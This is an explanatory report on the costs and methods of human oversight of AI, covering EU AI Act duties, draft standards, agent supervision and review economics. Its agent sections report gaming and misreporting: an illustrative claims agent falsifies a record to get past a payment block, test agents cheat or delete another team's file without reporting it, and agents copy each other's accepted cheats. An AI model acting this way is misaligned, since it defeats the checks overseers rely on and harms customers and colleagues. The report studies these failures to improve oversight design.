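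Incident rules set out what staff must report, to whom and how soon. Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A wrong deadline in a home insurance letter falls well below that, so the insurer needs its own, lower threshold, such as requiring a report whenever the same fault appears in three letters.

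The insurer should run new tests after any change to the model or the instructions. Yorke's experiment showed that even a small change that hardly affects accuracy can send far more or far fewer outputs to reviewers. The insurer could keep a fixed set of 200 past claims, have the system draft letters for them each time, and compare them with the previous letters. It should retest its handlers too. A new model may make fewer mistakes but different ones, and handlers who have learned to look for wrong deadlines may not notice that the letters now leave out the right to appeal. Some suppliers update models on their own schedule, so the contract should let the insurer stay on a chosen version or at least require the supplier to give notice of changes.

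### What the AI Act requires on logs and training

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. These duties will apply with the other high-risk rules, from December 2027 at the earliest.

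A log that meets these requirements may still be a poor record of human review. The Act expressly requires the log to identify the people who verified a result only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't expressly require the log to record the reviewer's edits, the time spent or the documents on the screen. Six months of storage is also short for some complaints. A rejected job applicant might learn only after eight months that an AI system had ranked them, and by then the employer could have lawfully deleted the log.

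The AI literacy duty is much broader because it applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. It therefore covers the insurer's letters, which the high-risk rules usually don't. Until July 2026, organisations had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. They must now take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, but the law expressly doesn't require them to guarantee a particular level for any individual. The measures must still take into account what staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it affects.

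According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed removing the duty from companies altogether, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in a softer form. An organisation could probably meet the new duty by offering a sensible course, even if some of its staff didn't understand it. That wouldn't be enough for high-risk systems, because a separate rule still requires organisations to give oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

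### What NIST and ISO add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to define and document their human oversight processes, as Naito notes. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists further risks that are unique to generated content or made worse by it, including confidently stated falsehoods and users' over-reliance on the system, and suggests actions for each. One action is to verify the sources and citations in outputs before deployment and during use. The profile also recommends keeping version histories and records of changes, which help staff investigate incidents. The insurer used this kind of record to trace its wrong deadline to last Tuesday.

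ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), and became a European standard in 2026. It requires an organisation to set up, maintain and improve an AI management system, meaning its policies, objectives and processes for AI. This involves internal audits, regular management reviews and a procedure for correcting failures. Outside bodies can certify the system.

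It helps oversight mainly by requiring somebody to check again later. But a certificate doesn't show that reviewers catch any particular share of errors unless the organisation chose a catch rate as one of its objectives. Certification also doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act, for which the EU is developing its own standards.

### The European standards are mostly drafts

The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write technical standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

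The first is EN 18286, on quality management for providers. CEN and CENELEC developed the standard, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17, which covers providers' procedures, records and internal accountability. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, following its citation. The standard offers little direct help to an insurer that buys its system from someone else.

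The standards closest to the reviewer's work are less advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft standard on logging, and *AI Risk Management* (2026) both went out for comment in May. The logging draft covers choosing events to log, protecting and retaining logs, and helping deployers monitor a system. It relies on a separate international standard for much of the technical detail. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that this international standard had reached its final draft by June.

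The draft on human oversight appeared in August, and the German standards body DIN took comments on it until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes reaction times, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and cases in which a person can't technically intervene in time. It also lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. If the final version keeps these sections, it will cover several matters the Act leaves vague. Companies can't yet rely on the draft for a presumption of compliance.

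A draft AI standard may become final quite quickly. Under an exceptional procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can skip the formal vote if the consultation on the draft goes well. The drafters then deal with the comments in the next version. This helps companies that need a standard before December 2027, but a flaw raised during the consultation could remain in the first edition.

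A non-governmental organisation has also complained that private bodies write these influential rules without enough transparency. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the European Commission but suggested ways to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*).

### What needs upkeep

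Some of this infrastructure is a one-off project, but most of it also needs continuing work.

| Component | One-off work | Continuing work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and version record | Building the database | Noting every change, storing the records and deleting them on time |
| Source documents | Connecting the claims and policy systems | Adding new policy versions and repairing broken connections |
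| Review screen | Designing the layout, links and buttons | Testing catch rates and fixing wrong links |
| Measurement | Writing software to plant errors and draw samples | Inventing new errors, doing second reviews and reading the results |
| Escalation and correction | Writing the rules | Keeping named people available and answering them on time |
| Training | Preparing the first course | Teaching new staff, and updating the examples when the model changes |
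| Stop switch | Building the control | Practising its use and updating the continuity plan |

Neglect is hard to notice because most of these components look the same when they no longer work. The escalation button stays on the screen after the senior handler who receives the cases has left the company. Last year's planted errors still produce a catch rate, even if the current model no longer makes those mistakes. The insurer could find such problems by running a drill twice a year. It would send a letter with a doubtful refusal through the escalation route, time the answer, and then switch off the drafting system for an afternoon.

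## Supervising AI agents while they work

Suppose the insurer replaces its letter-drafting system with an AI agent that settles small claims. For each claim, the agent reads the policy and the plumber's report, works out what the insurer owes, updates the claim record, pays the customer and sends an email. A handler who used to check a letter now has to judge the agent's plan, its actions and the result.

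The result can look right even when one of the actions was wrong. Say the payment software blocks a claim because the recorded cause of damage is a slow leak, which the policy excludes. The agent changes the record to "burst pipe", and the payment goes through. The email is clear and the sum matches the plumber's invoice. A handler who compares the result with the claim file will find no fault, because the agent has altered the file, and could discover the change only from a log of the agent's actions.

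Timing also matters more than it did with drafts, because the handler can correct a draft but can't unsend an email and may struggle to recover a payment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones. The estimate is rough, because a Claude model classified the actions and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

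Users who complain about agents often say that the agents did more than anyone asked. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. Software labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions. It rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of the reports and as irreversible or critical in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so the figures don't measure how often agents go wrong.

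### How developers supervise agents

Software developers have used agents more than most other workers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each and found four kinds of oversight work.

Some supervision happens before the agent has a task. Some developers write standing instructions, decide how much the agent may do alone, and list things it must never delete. Others accept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over the agent either way, and one didn't know which AI model the agent used because another team had set it up.

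Developers also ask the agent for a plan, question that plan, and divide the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One participant sometimes writes the central lines of code when the agent repeatedly fails to do what was intended. Planning takes effort, but changing a design is easier than changing finished code. Participants couldn't always tell in advance how much detailed guidance an agent needed, or when giving it would take more work than the agent saved.

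People seem to keep most of their influence while an agent works. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. To check the agent's decisions, they have to watch it work or review the results afterwards.

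Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning as it worked, and the rest only skimmed it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a task that took unusually long. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so one participant preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Reviewing finished work took up most of the discussion. One developer reads and approves every line, because colleagues may ask how the code works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes that nobody will rely on. Reviewing is slow partly because the developer didn't write the code. One participant spent "quite a bit of time" understanding a program to change something as small as a font size. An agent asked to fix one fault may also alter other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again.

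The sample is narrow. The researchers worked at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 participants, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, so the four kinds of oversight may be less orderly than they look. Most participants also had generous computing budgets and gave their agents small tasks.

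That last point may explain why they watched so little. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and some agents have since begun to work alone for longer. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile length of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A mistake found only at the end wastes more work in a 45-minute task than in a one-minute task.

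### Shortcuts in reviewing the result

Dhanorkar and colleagues also describe four shortcuts that developers take when they review an agent's work.

Some supervisors check the agent's plan and assume that it followed it. This shortens the review, but the claims agent's plan to "check the cause of damage, then pay" would look faultless whether or not the agent carried it out properly. The agent's own account of its work isn't a reliable substitute either. One participant estimated that 10% of the time, the agent confidently gave the wrong reason for what it had done.

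Others treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. This is the most defensible of the shortcuts, because anyone can run the tests again. But the tests may have gaps, and sometimes the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

A third group skims the function names, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram the agent drew of how data moves through the program. Such a diagram can quickly expose a missing component, but it can also repeat the misunderstanding that caused a fault, because the same agent drew it.

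The last shortcut is to trust the agent with work the developer doesn't know well. One developer who was new to the programming language Go used an agent to write a feature in it and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gives the same request to two agents and feels more confident when they agree. That agreement may be weak evidence, because different models often made the same mistakes in Kohli's experiment with nine AI judges.

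Knowledge of the subject seems to help. Anthropic found hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of Claude Code sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and in 28% to 33% of sessions where the user seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a supervisor may need a working knowledge of the field more than deep expertise. However, an AI model judged both the user's knowledge and the session's success from the same transcript, which could make the link look stronger than it is.

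Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce too much for anyone to check completely. That fairly describes the developers' position, but nobody tested the code the developers approved, so the interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through.

### When the agent games the check

Shortcuts are riskiest with an agent that passes checks without properly doing the task, as the claims agent did when it changed the cause of damage. Researchers call this "reward hacking", and how often it happens depends heavily on the model.

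The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

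The table combines Gray Swan's figures with figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. The last column assumes a reviewer catches 70% of the cheating.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs per 1,000 | Runs that escape review |
|---|---|---|---|
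| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186 | 56 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509 | 153 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 | 188 |

The reviewer would have to catch more than 99.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating runs to let only two through. An organisation that can choose between models can therefore reduce the number of errors its reviewers miss far more by switching from one of the worst models than by training the reviewers.

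The rates won't carry over exactly to an insurer's claims, and with only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% may be due to chance. The rates also measure only cheating, and a model that never cheats can still misread a policy. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating than of Gemini 3.8 Flash's, because people tend to miss more of the faults they rarely see.

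Agents that share their work are also harder to supervise because cheating can spread among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

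Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. A supervisor who rejects one agent's work should therefore remove it from any record the other agents can read, so that they don't copy it.

### What happens to code after review

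If reviewers let through many of an agent's mistakes, other people will probably have to repair or remove some of the code later. Good measurements of this are scarce. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) brings together eight sources on the burden of checking AI-written code. Seven are blogs, posts and similar accounts by practitioners, and the article acknowledges that large or long-running studies remain limited.

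The evidence is clearer that there is more code to review. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite an analysis by Sarkar, which found that organisations using the agent in the coding tool Cursor accepted 26% more changes into the shared versions of their programs than organisations without it. Unless reviews became shorter, people at those organisations had about a quarter more reviewing to do.

The newsletter writer rikngeek, in *The 2026 Agentic Coding Report Is Out*, relays much larger figures. Teams that use AI heavily reportedly merge 98% more changes, while review time has risen by 91%. The second figure could mean several things. If it refers to reviewers' total hours, each change received slightly less time than before. If it refers to time per change, total reviewing time nearly quadrupled. And if "review time" runs from submission to approval, much of the increase may be time spent waiting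 for a reviewer.

The most useful figures on faults found later come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, engineers deleted or reverted agent-written and human-written code at the same rate. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that adopters added much more code.

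An equal revert rate is encouraging, but it still means more repairs when there is more code. Changes per engineer had risen to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, so if engineers kept reverting the same share, each would revert about five times as many as before. The rate also omits faults that nobody has noticed yet. As the researchers acknowledge, engineers didn't adopt agents at random, so early adopters may have been more productive anyway.

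### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

The most direct way to supervise an agent is with approval prompts, which stop it until a person accepts or refuses its next action. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic. A typical session has about four user requests, each followed by around ten actions, so it could produce about 40 prompts.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many of these prompts. Suppose one in 1,000 of the claims agent's actions is harmful. A handler who spends ten seconds on each prompt would work for nearly three hours, on average, before seeing a harmful action. By then, the handler may be pressing "approve" out of habit.

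Even an alert handler could mistake a prompt that asks to change the cause of damage to "burst pipe" for a routine correction. The request looks suspicious only to someone who remembers that the payment software has just blocked the claim.

Many Claude Code users stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of growing trust, but fatigue would produce the same pattern, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

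Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving actions to stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of 500,000 sampled interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

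The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognises that a request is ambiguous, but it wouldn't help with the altered claim record unless the agent asked about the change.

People were less involved in harder tasks. Among the customer-built agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Long tasks have more steps to approve, so people may stop approving each step on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

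The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic opposes rules requiring approval of every action, which it says create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they run with fewer interruptions, but its argument fits what psychologists know about searching for rare targets. However, its usage data don't show whether people who interrupt agents prevent more harm than people who approve each step.

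### One person and many agents

An employee who runs several agents has even less attention for each. At Anthropic, agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Some employees respond with what the study calls "meta-work", such as building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring their progress. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. These figures don't measure the share of time staff spend on supervision, because sessions differ in length, work outside them is excluded, and building the tools is counted along with using them.

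Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee. If a manager treats the waiting as waste and pushes staff to answer faster, the company may get more output that is checked less well.

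### Designs that need fewer prompts

An organisation can reduce approval prompts without leaving the agent unsupervised. Suppose the claims agent's 40 actions consist of 30 lookups, eight changes to the claim record, one payment to the customer and one email.

| Design | How the insurer could use it | Prompts per claim | What the insurer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The agent asks before each step | 40 | Almost seven minutes per claim, and much of the handler's attention |
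| Narrow permissions | The agent can read the file and prepare drafts, but can't change the record, pay or send | 0 | The handler has to finish the job |
| Reversible actions | Software keeps old versions of the record and holds payments and emails until 5 p.m. | 0 | Speed, and any protection if nobody looks before 5 p.m. |
| Approval for listed actions | The agent asks only before it pays or sends | 2 | A check on the other 38 actions |
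| Automated screening | A second AI model refers doubtful actions to the handler | 2, if it refers 5% | Any harmful actions that the second model misses |

Narrow permissions are the only one of these designs that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. In Gray Swan's test, an agent that could delete only its own team's files couldn't have deleted another team's. A list of forbidden actions is easier to work with than a list of permitted ones, but it blocks only the actions somebody foresaw. Tight limits also create pressure to loosen them, since a handler who has to enter every payment by hand may soon want the agent to do it.

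Reversible actions suit files and records, because software can store old versions cheaply. They work less well once information has left the organisation. Holding an email until 5 p.m. gives the handler time to stop it, but after that, a correction can't undo what the customer has read. Other systems may also act on a wrong record before anyone restores the old one. The handler has moved from in the loop to on the loop, so the insurer needs to make sure someone checks the held payments.

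When the agent must get approval for listed actions, the handler sees the two steps that are hardest to reverse. But by the time the agent asks to pay, it has already changed "slow leak" to "burst pipe", and the request matches the altered claim record. The insurer could fix this by having the payment prompt show every change the agent made to the record, with the old and new values. The handler would then see the changed cause of damage next to the payment amount.

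Automated screening can cover all 40 actions, but most of its warnings may be false. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the second model refers 50, at least 49 will be false alarms. The second model also needs to see the sequence of actions. In Ghafouri's experiment with patient records, AI judges couldn't tell faulty work from correct work until they had the agent's full record.

These designs work better together. The insurer could let the agent read the claim file and draft emails freely, but block it from changing the cause of damage. The insurer could also hold payments until the end of the day and ask the handler to approve each one, with the list of changes on the screen. The handler would then see one or two prompts per claim and have a reason to read them.

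## What oversight costs

The most visible cost of a human check is the time a reviewer spends reading. An organisation also pays for at least seven other things, some of them even when nobody is reviewing.

| Cost | What it covers | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Reading outputs and looking up sources | Minutes per output, at the reviewer's hourly cost |
| Rework | Correcting, regenerating or rewriting faulty outputs | Minutes per fix, for each fault caught |
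| Delay | The time outputs wait for a reviewer | Extra calls, missed deadlines and lost sales |
| Escaped errors | Complaints, refunds and harm to recipients | Past cases, including what the recipients lost |
| False alarms | Sound outputs that reviewers send back | Minutes wasted on each wrong rejection |
| Fixed systems and staff | Software, records and the people who maintain and test them | Monthly bills and salaries |
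| Training | Courses, and the work staff miss while attending | Fees plus hours of pay |
| Keeping expertise alive | Work that staff do without AI to stay in practice | The extra minutes this takes |

Few of these costs appear in the accounts as oversight. Software comes with an invoice, but review time is included in salaries, and an error that reviewers miss may appear as a refund in another department's budget. In software development, Gəruslu also counts the effort of fitting AI-written code into the rest of a system as a cost.

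*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts two ways of measuring the time AI saves. A stopwatch measures how long a worker takes with and without AI. A ledger also includes the errors left in the finished work and the time someone later spends on them. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but one morning spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

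Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. The second analyst saves 28 minutes more than the first but sends a brief that still contains both wrong figures.

### From apparent saving to net saving

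Suppose an energy supplier sends customers 10,000 letters a month. Its staff cost $40 an hour and take 20 minutes to write a letter by hand, or two minutes to prompt an AI system to write it. Prompting costs $13,333 a month, compared with $133,333 for writing by hand, an apparent saving of $120,000.

The net monthly saving, S, also takes account of the main costs of oversight:

S = N × [w(h − p − v − qdr)/60 − c(q(1 − d) − e)] − F

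| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Letters per month | 10,000 |
| w | Cost of an hour of staff time | $40 |
| h | Minutes to write a letter by hand | 20 |
| p | Minutes to prompt the AI system | 2 |
| v | Minutes to review a draft | 6 |
| q | Share of drafts that are faulty | 15% |
| d | Catch rate | 80% |
| r | Minutes to fix a fault | 12 |
| c | Cost of an escaped error | $50 |
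| e | Share of handwritten letters with an error | 1% |
| F | Fixed costs per month | $25,000 |

The first part inside the square brackets is the value of the staff time saved on each letter. Reviewers check every letter but fix only a share q × d, because they can fix only the faults they find. The second part is the cost of the additional errors that reach customers. It subtracts e because people make mistakes without AI too.

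Reviewers find 1,200 of the 1,500 faulty drafts and miss 300. Letters written without AI would have contained 100 errors, so customers receive 200 more errors than before. The fixed costs might consist of $12,000 for two people who maintain the tools and test the reviewers, $10,000 for software and $3,000 for training.

| | Six-minute review | 14-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent saving | $120,000 | $120,000 |
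| Review time | −$40,000 | −$93,333 |
| Fixing 1,200 drafts | −$9,600 | −$9,600 |
| 200 additional errors | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Fixed costs | −$25,000 | −$25,000 |
| Net saving | $35,400 | −$17,933 |

With a six-minute review, the supplier keeps less than a third of the apparent saving. In the second column, reviewers don't know the customer and must first read the account history and old bills. The supplier then loses about $17,900 a month, even though the AI system and its drafts are the same.

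### What changes the result most

Each additional minute of review costs the supplier $6,667 a month, so its saving disappears if the average review takes longer than about 11.3 minutes. Halving the review time to three minutes would add $20,000 to the monthly saving, provided reviewers still caught as many faults. Cutting the share of faulty drafts from 15% to 5% would add only $16,400 if reviewers still spent six minutes on each letter. A manager might reasonably start with a screen that shows the customer's bills next to the letter, rather than with a better AI model.

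Volume matters too, because the fixed costs stay the same however many letters the supplier sends. It gains $6.04 per letter before fixed costs, so it needs about 4,140 letters a month to break even. A firm with the same staff, drafts and software would lose money if it sent fewer.

The formula omits false alarms, delay and practice. If reviewers wrongly send back 4% of the 8,500 sound drafts and staff spend 12 minutes on each, false alarms cost about $2,700 a month. If slow review leads 300 customers to call for an answer and each call takes ten minutes, the delay costs another $2,000. Writing 500 letters by hand to keep skills fresh costs about $3,000 more than using AI, even after allowing for the errors this avoids. These three costs together reduce the saving to about $28,000.

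Much of the saving is also staff time rather than cash. After reviews and fixes, the AI system frees 1,760 hours a month, worth $70,400. The supplier benefits if it uses those hours for other work or employs fewer people. If the same staff just do less work, the supplier pays the same wages, plus $25,000 in fixed costs and $10,000 for the additional errors.

The $50 for an escaped error includes losses to both the supplier and its customers. If customers bear $40 of it, for example by spending an hour getting a wrong bill corrected, the supplier's own accounts show a net saving of $43,400. The extra $8,000 is a cost it has passed on to its customers.

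### What workers say about the time they lose

Workday (2026), which sells software for managing staff and finances, announced that "nearly 40%" of the time AI saves is lost to fixing poor output. Its full report, *Beyond Productivity*, gives the figure as 37%. The figure comes from a survey of 3,200 people that the research firm Hanover conducted for Workday in November 2025. All of them worked full time at large or medium-sized companies and used AI or encountered it in their daily work, and half were directors or more senior.

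That percentage compares the hours a week respondents estimated they saved by using AI with the hours they estimated they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output from others. Comparing the totals makes some sense, because a draft that one employee produces quickly with AI can take a colleague time to fix. But the second estimate leaves out the time people spend checking their own AI output. If they didn't subtract that time from their savings either, the true share lost is higher than 37%. Workday calculated the totals from the midpoints of the ranges people chose, so the figure is approximate.

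The survey of 6,000 office workers covered a wider set of tasks. Glean, which sells workplace AI, ran the survey in the United States, Britain and Australia and published the results in June 2026 as *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026). Glean's longer account, *The hidden work of making AI usable*, reports that these workers also spent an average of 6.4 hours a week making AI useful, including 2.3 hours giving it context, 2.2 supervising its output and 1.7 debugging its mistakes.

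Supervision alone therefore took up 20% of the reported saving, supervision and debugging together took up 35%, and the full 6.4 hours took up 58%. In the letters example, reviews and fixes use 1,240 of the 3,000 hours apparently saved, or 41%. With 14-minute reviews, the share rises to 86%. Workday's 37%, Glean's 35% and the example's 41% are similar partly by coincidence, since each covers different activities.

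It is also unclear whether Glean's 11 hours are a gross or a net saving. The company treats them as gross and says that more than half of the time is offset by other work. But workers asked how much time AI saves may already have subtracted the time they spend correcting it, in which case subtracting the 6.4 hours would count that time twice.

The 2.2 hours of supervision may also be less than the work requires. In the same survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked, and 12% said they send output they believe is wrong. When people skip checks, reported supervision time stays low until the errors come back.

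BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford researchers surveyed 1,150 US desk workers about "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. About 40% had received some in the previous month. BetterUp says each piece took recipients an average of one hour and 51 minutes to deal with, while Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) gives one hour and 56 minutes. In later surveys of nearly 2,300 people in the United States, Canada and Britain up to March 2026, BetterUp still found an average of roughly two hours.

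BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. The annual total fits if the cost falls only on the 40% or so who receive such work, since applying it to all 10,000 would give over $22 million.

Only part of those two hours is a loss to the organisation. BetterUp says recipients spent about 20 minutes longer on each piece than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. The organisation loses those 20 minutes, plus the time the sender spent on the AI version. The rest of the recipient's time replaces work the sender would have done, though this can still be expensive if the recipient is a senior specialist. The survey covered only pieces that turned out badly, so it can't be used to estimate the average cost of checking AI output.

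All three sponsors sell products or services related to the problem they measured. The largest item in Glean's survey, for example, is the time workers spend giving AI missing context, which vendors of workplace AI tools often promise to reduce. The answers may still be accurate, but the sponsors chose the questions and the headline figures. A bigger weakness is that every figure depends on people's memory of how they spent their time.

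### What happens when somebody times the work

People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed AI for some tasks and prohibited it for the rest. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had shortened their work by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

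The developers reported their own task times but also recorded their screens. The researchers analysed 84 hours of usable video, labelling what the developers were doing about every ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

Reviewing therefore accounted for only part of the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing takes 9% of the longer time, or about 11 minutes. Removing all of that review would still leave the developer eight minutes slower than without AI. Prompting, waiting and idle time also contributed, and AI helped the developers less because they already knew their projects so well.

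Lijo re-examined the data and found that developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing AI-assisted work after a colleague reviewed it, compared with 9.7 minutes for work without AI. This difference could be due to chance. Lijo also found that total working time, which matters most for a budget, rose by 24% with AI. The 19% figure describes the change for a typical task.

These two measures can give opposite results. Suppose AI lengthens nine ten-minute tasks to 12 minutes each but shortens a 300-minute task to 240. Nine of the ten tasks take longer, but total time falls from 390 minutes to 348. A company that reports time savings should therefore say whether it averaged the percentage change across tasks or compared total hours.

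The slowdown measured in early 2025 is a poor guide to current AI. Becker and colleagues' organisation, METR, began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for returning participants and by 4% for new ones, though both results are compatible with no change or a slight slowdown. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without it.

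Measuring the time was also harder because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't easily say how long either task had taken. The same problem will affect any organisation that tries to record the time its employees spend supervising agents. An employee who glances at three agents during ten minutes of writing an email will probably record ten minutes of email.

Checking takes up more of the time saved when the work is long and specialised. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing financial analyses and legal documents. Experts estimated that 220 of the tasks would take them an average of 404 minutes each. Other experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess the results, according to software logs.

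GPT-5, a 2025 model, finished these tasks about 90 times as fast as an expert, but its work beat the human version only 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what would happen if an expert reviewed each result and redid the whole task whenever the AI's version wasn't better. On average, the expert would spend 109 minutes on review and 246 on redoing work, plus about five waiting for the model. The total would be 360 minutes, compared with 404 without AI, which is only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, an older model, the process would have been slower than working without AI.

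The calculation underestimates how much AI speeds up the work, because a result can be worse than an expert's and still be usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing results, they called only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only that share, the process would be roughly 2.2 times as fast. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time normally spent reviewing the human expert's work.

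The calculation is optimistic in other ways. It assumes that reviewers recognise every unsatisfactory result, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The 109-minute figure comes from experts comparing finished pieces of work for a study, which may take more or less time than checking one piece before using it.

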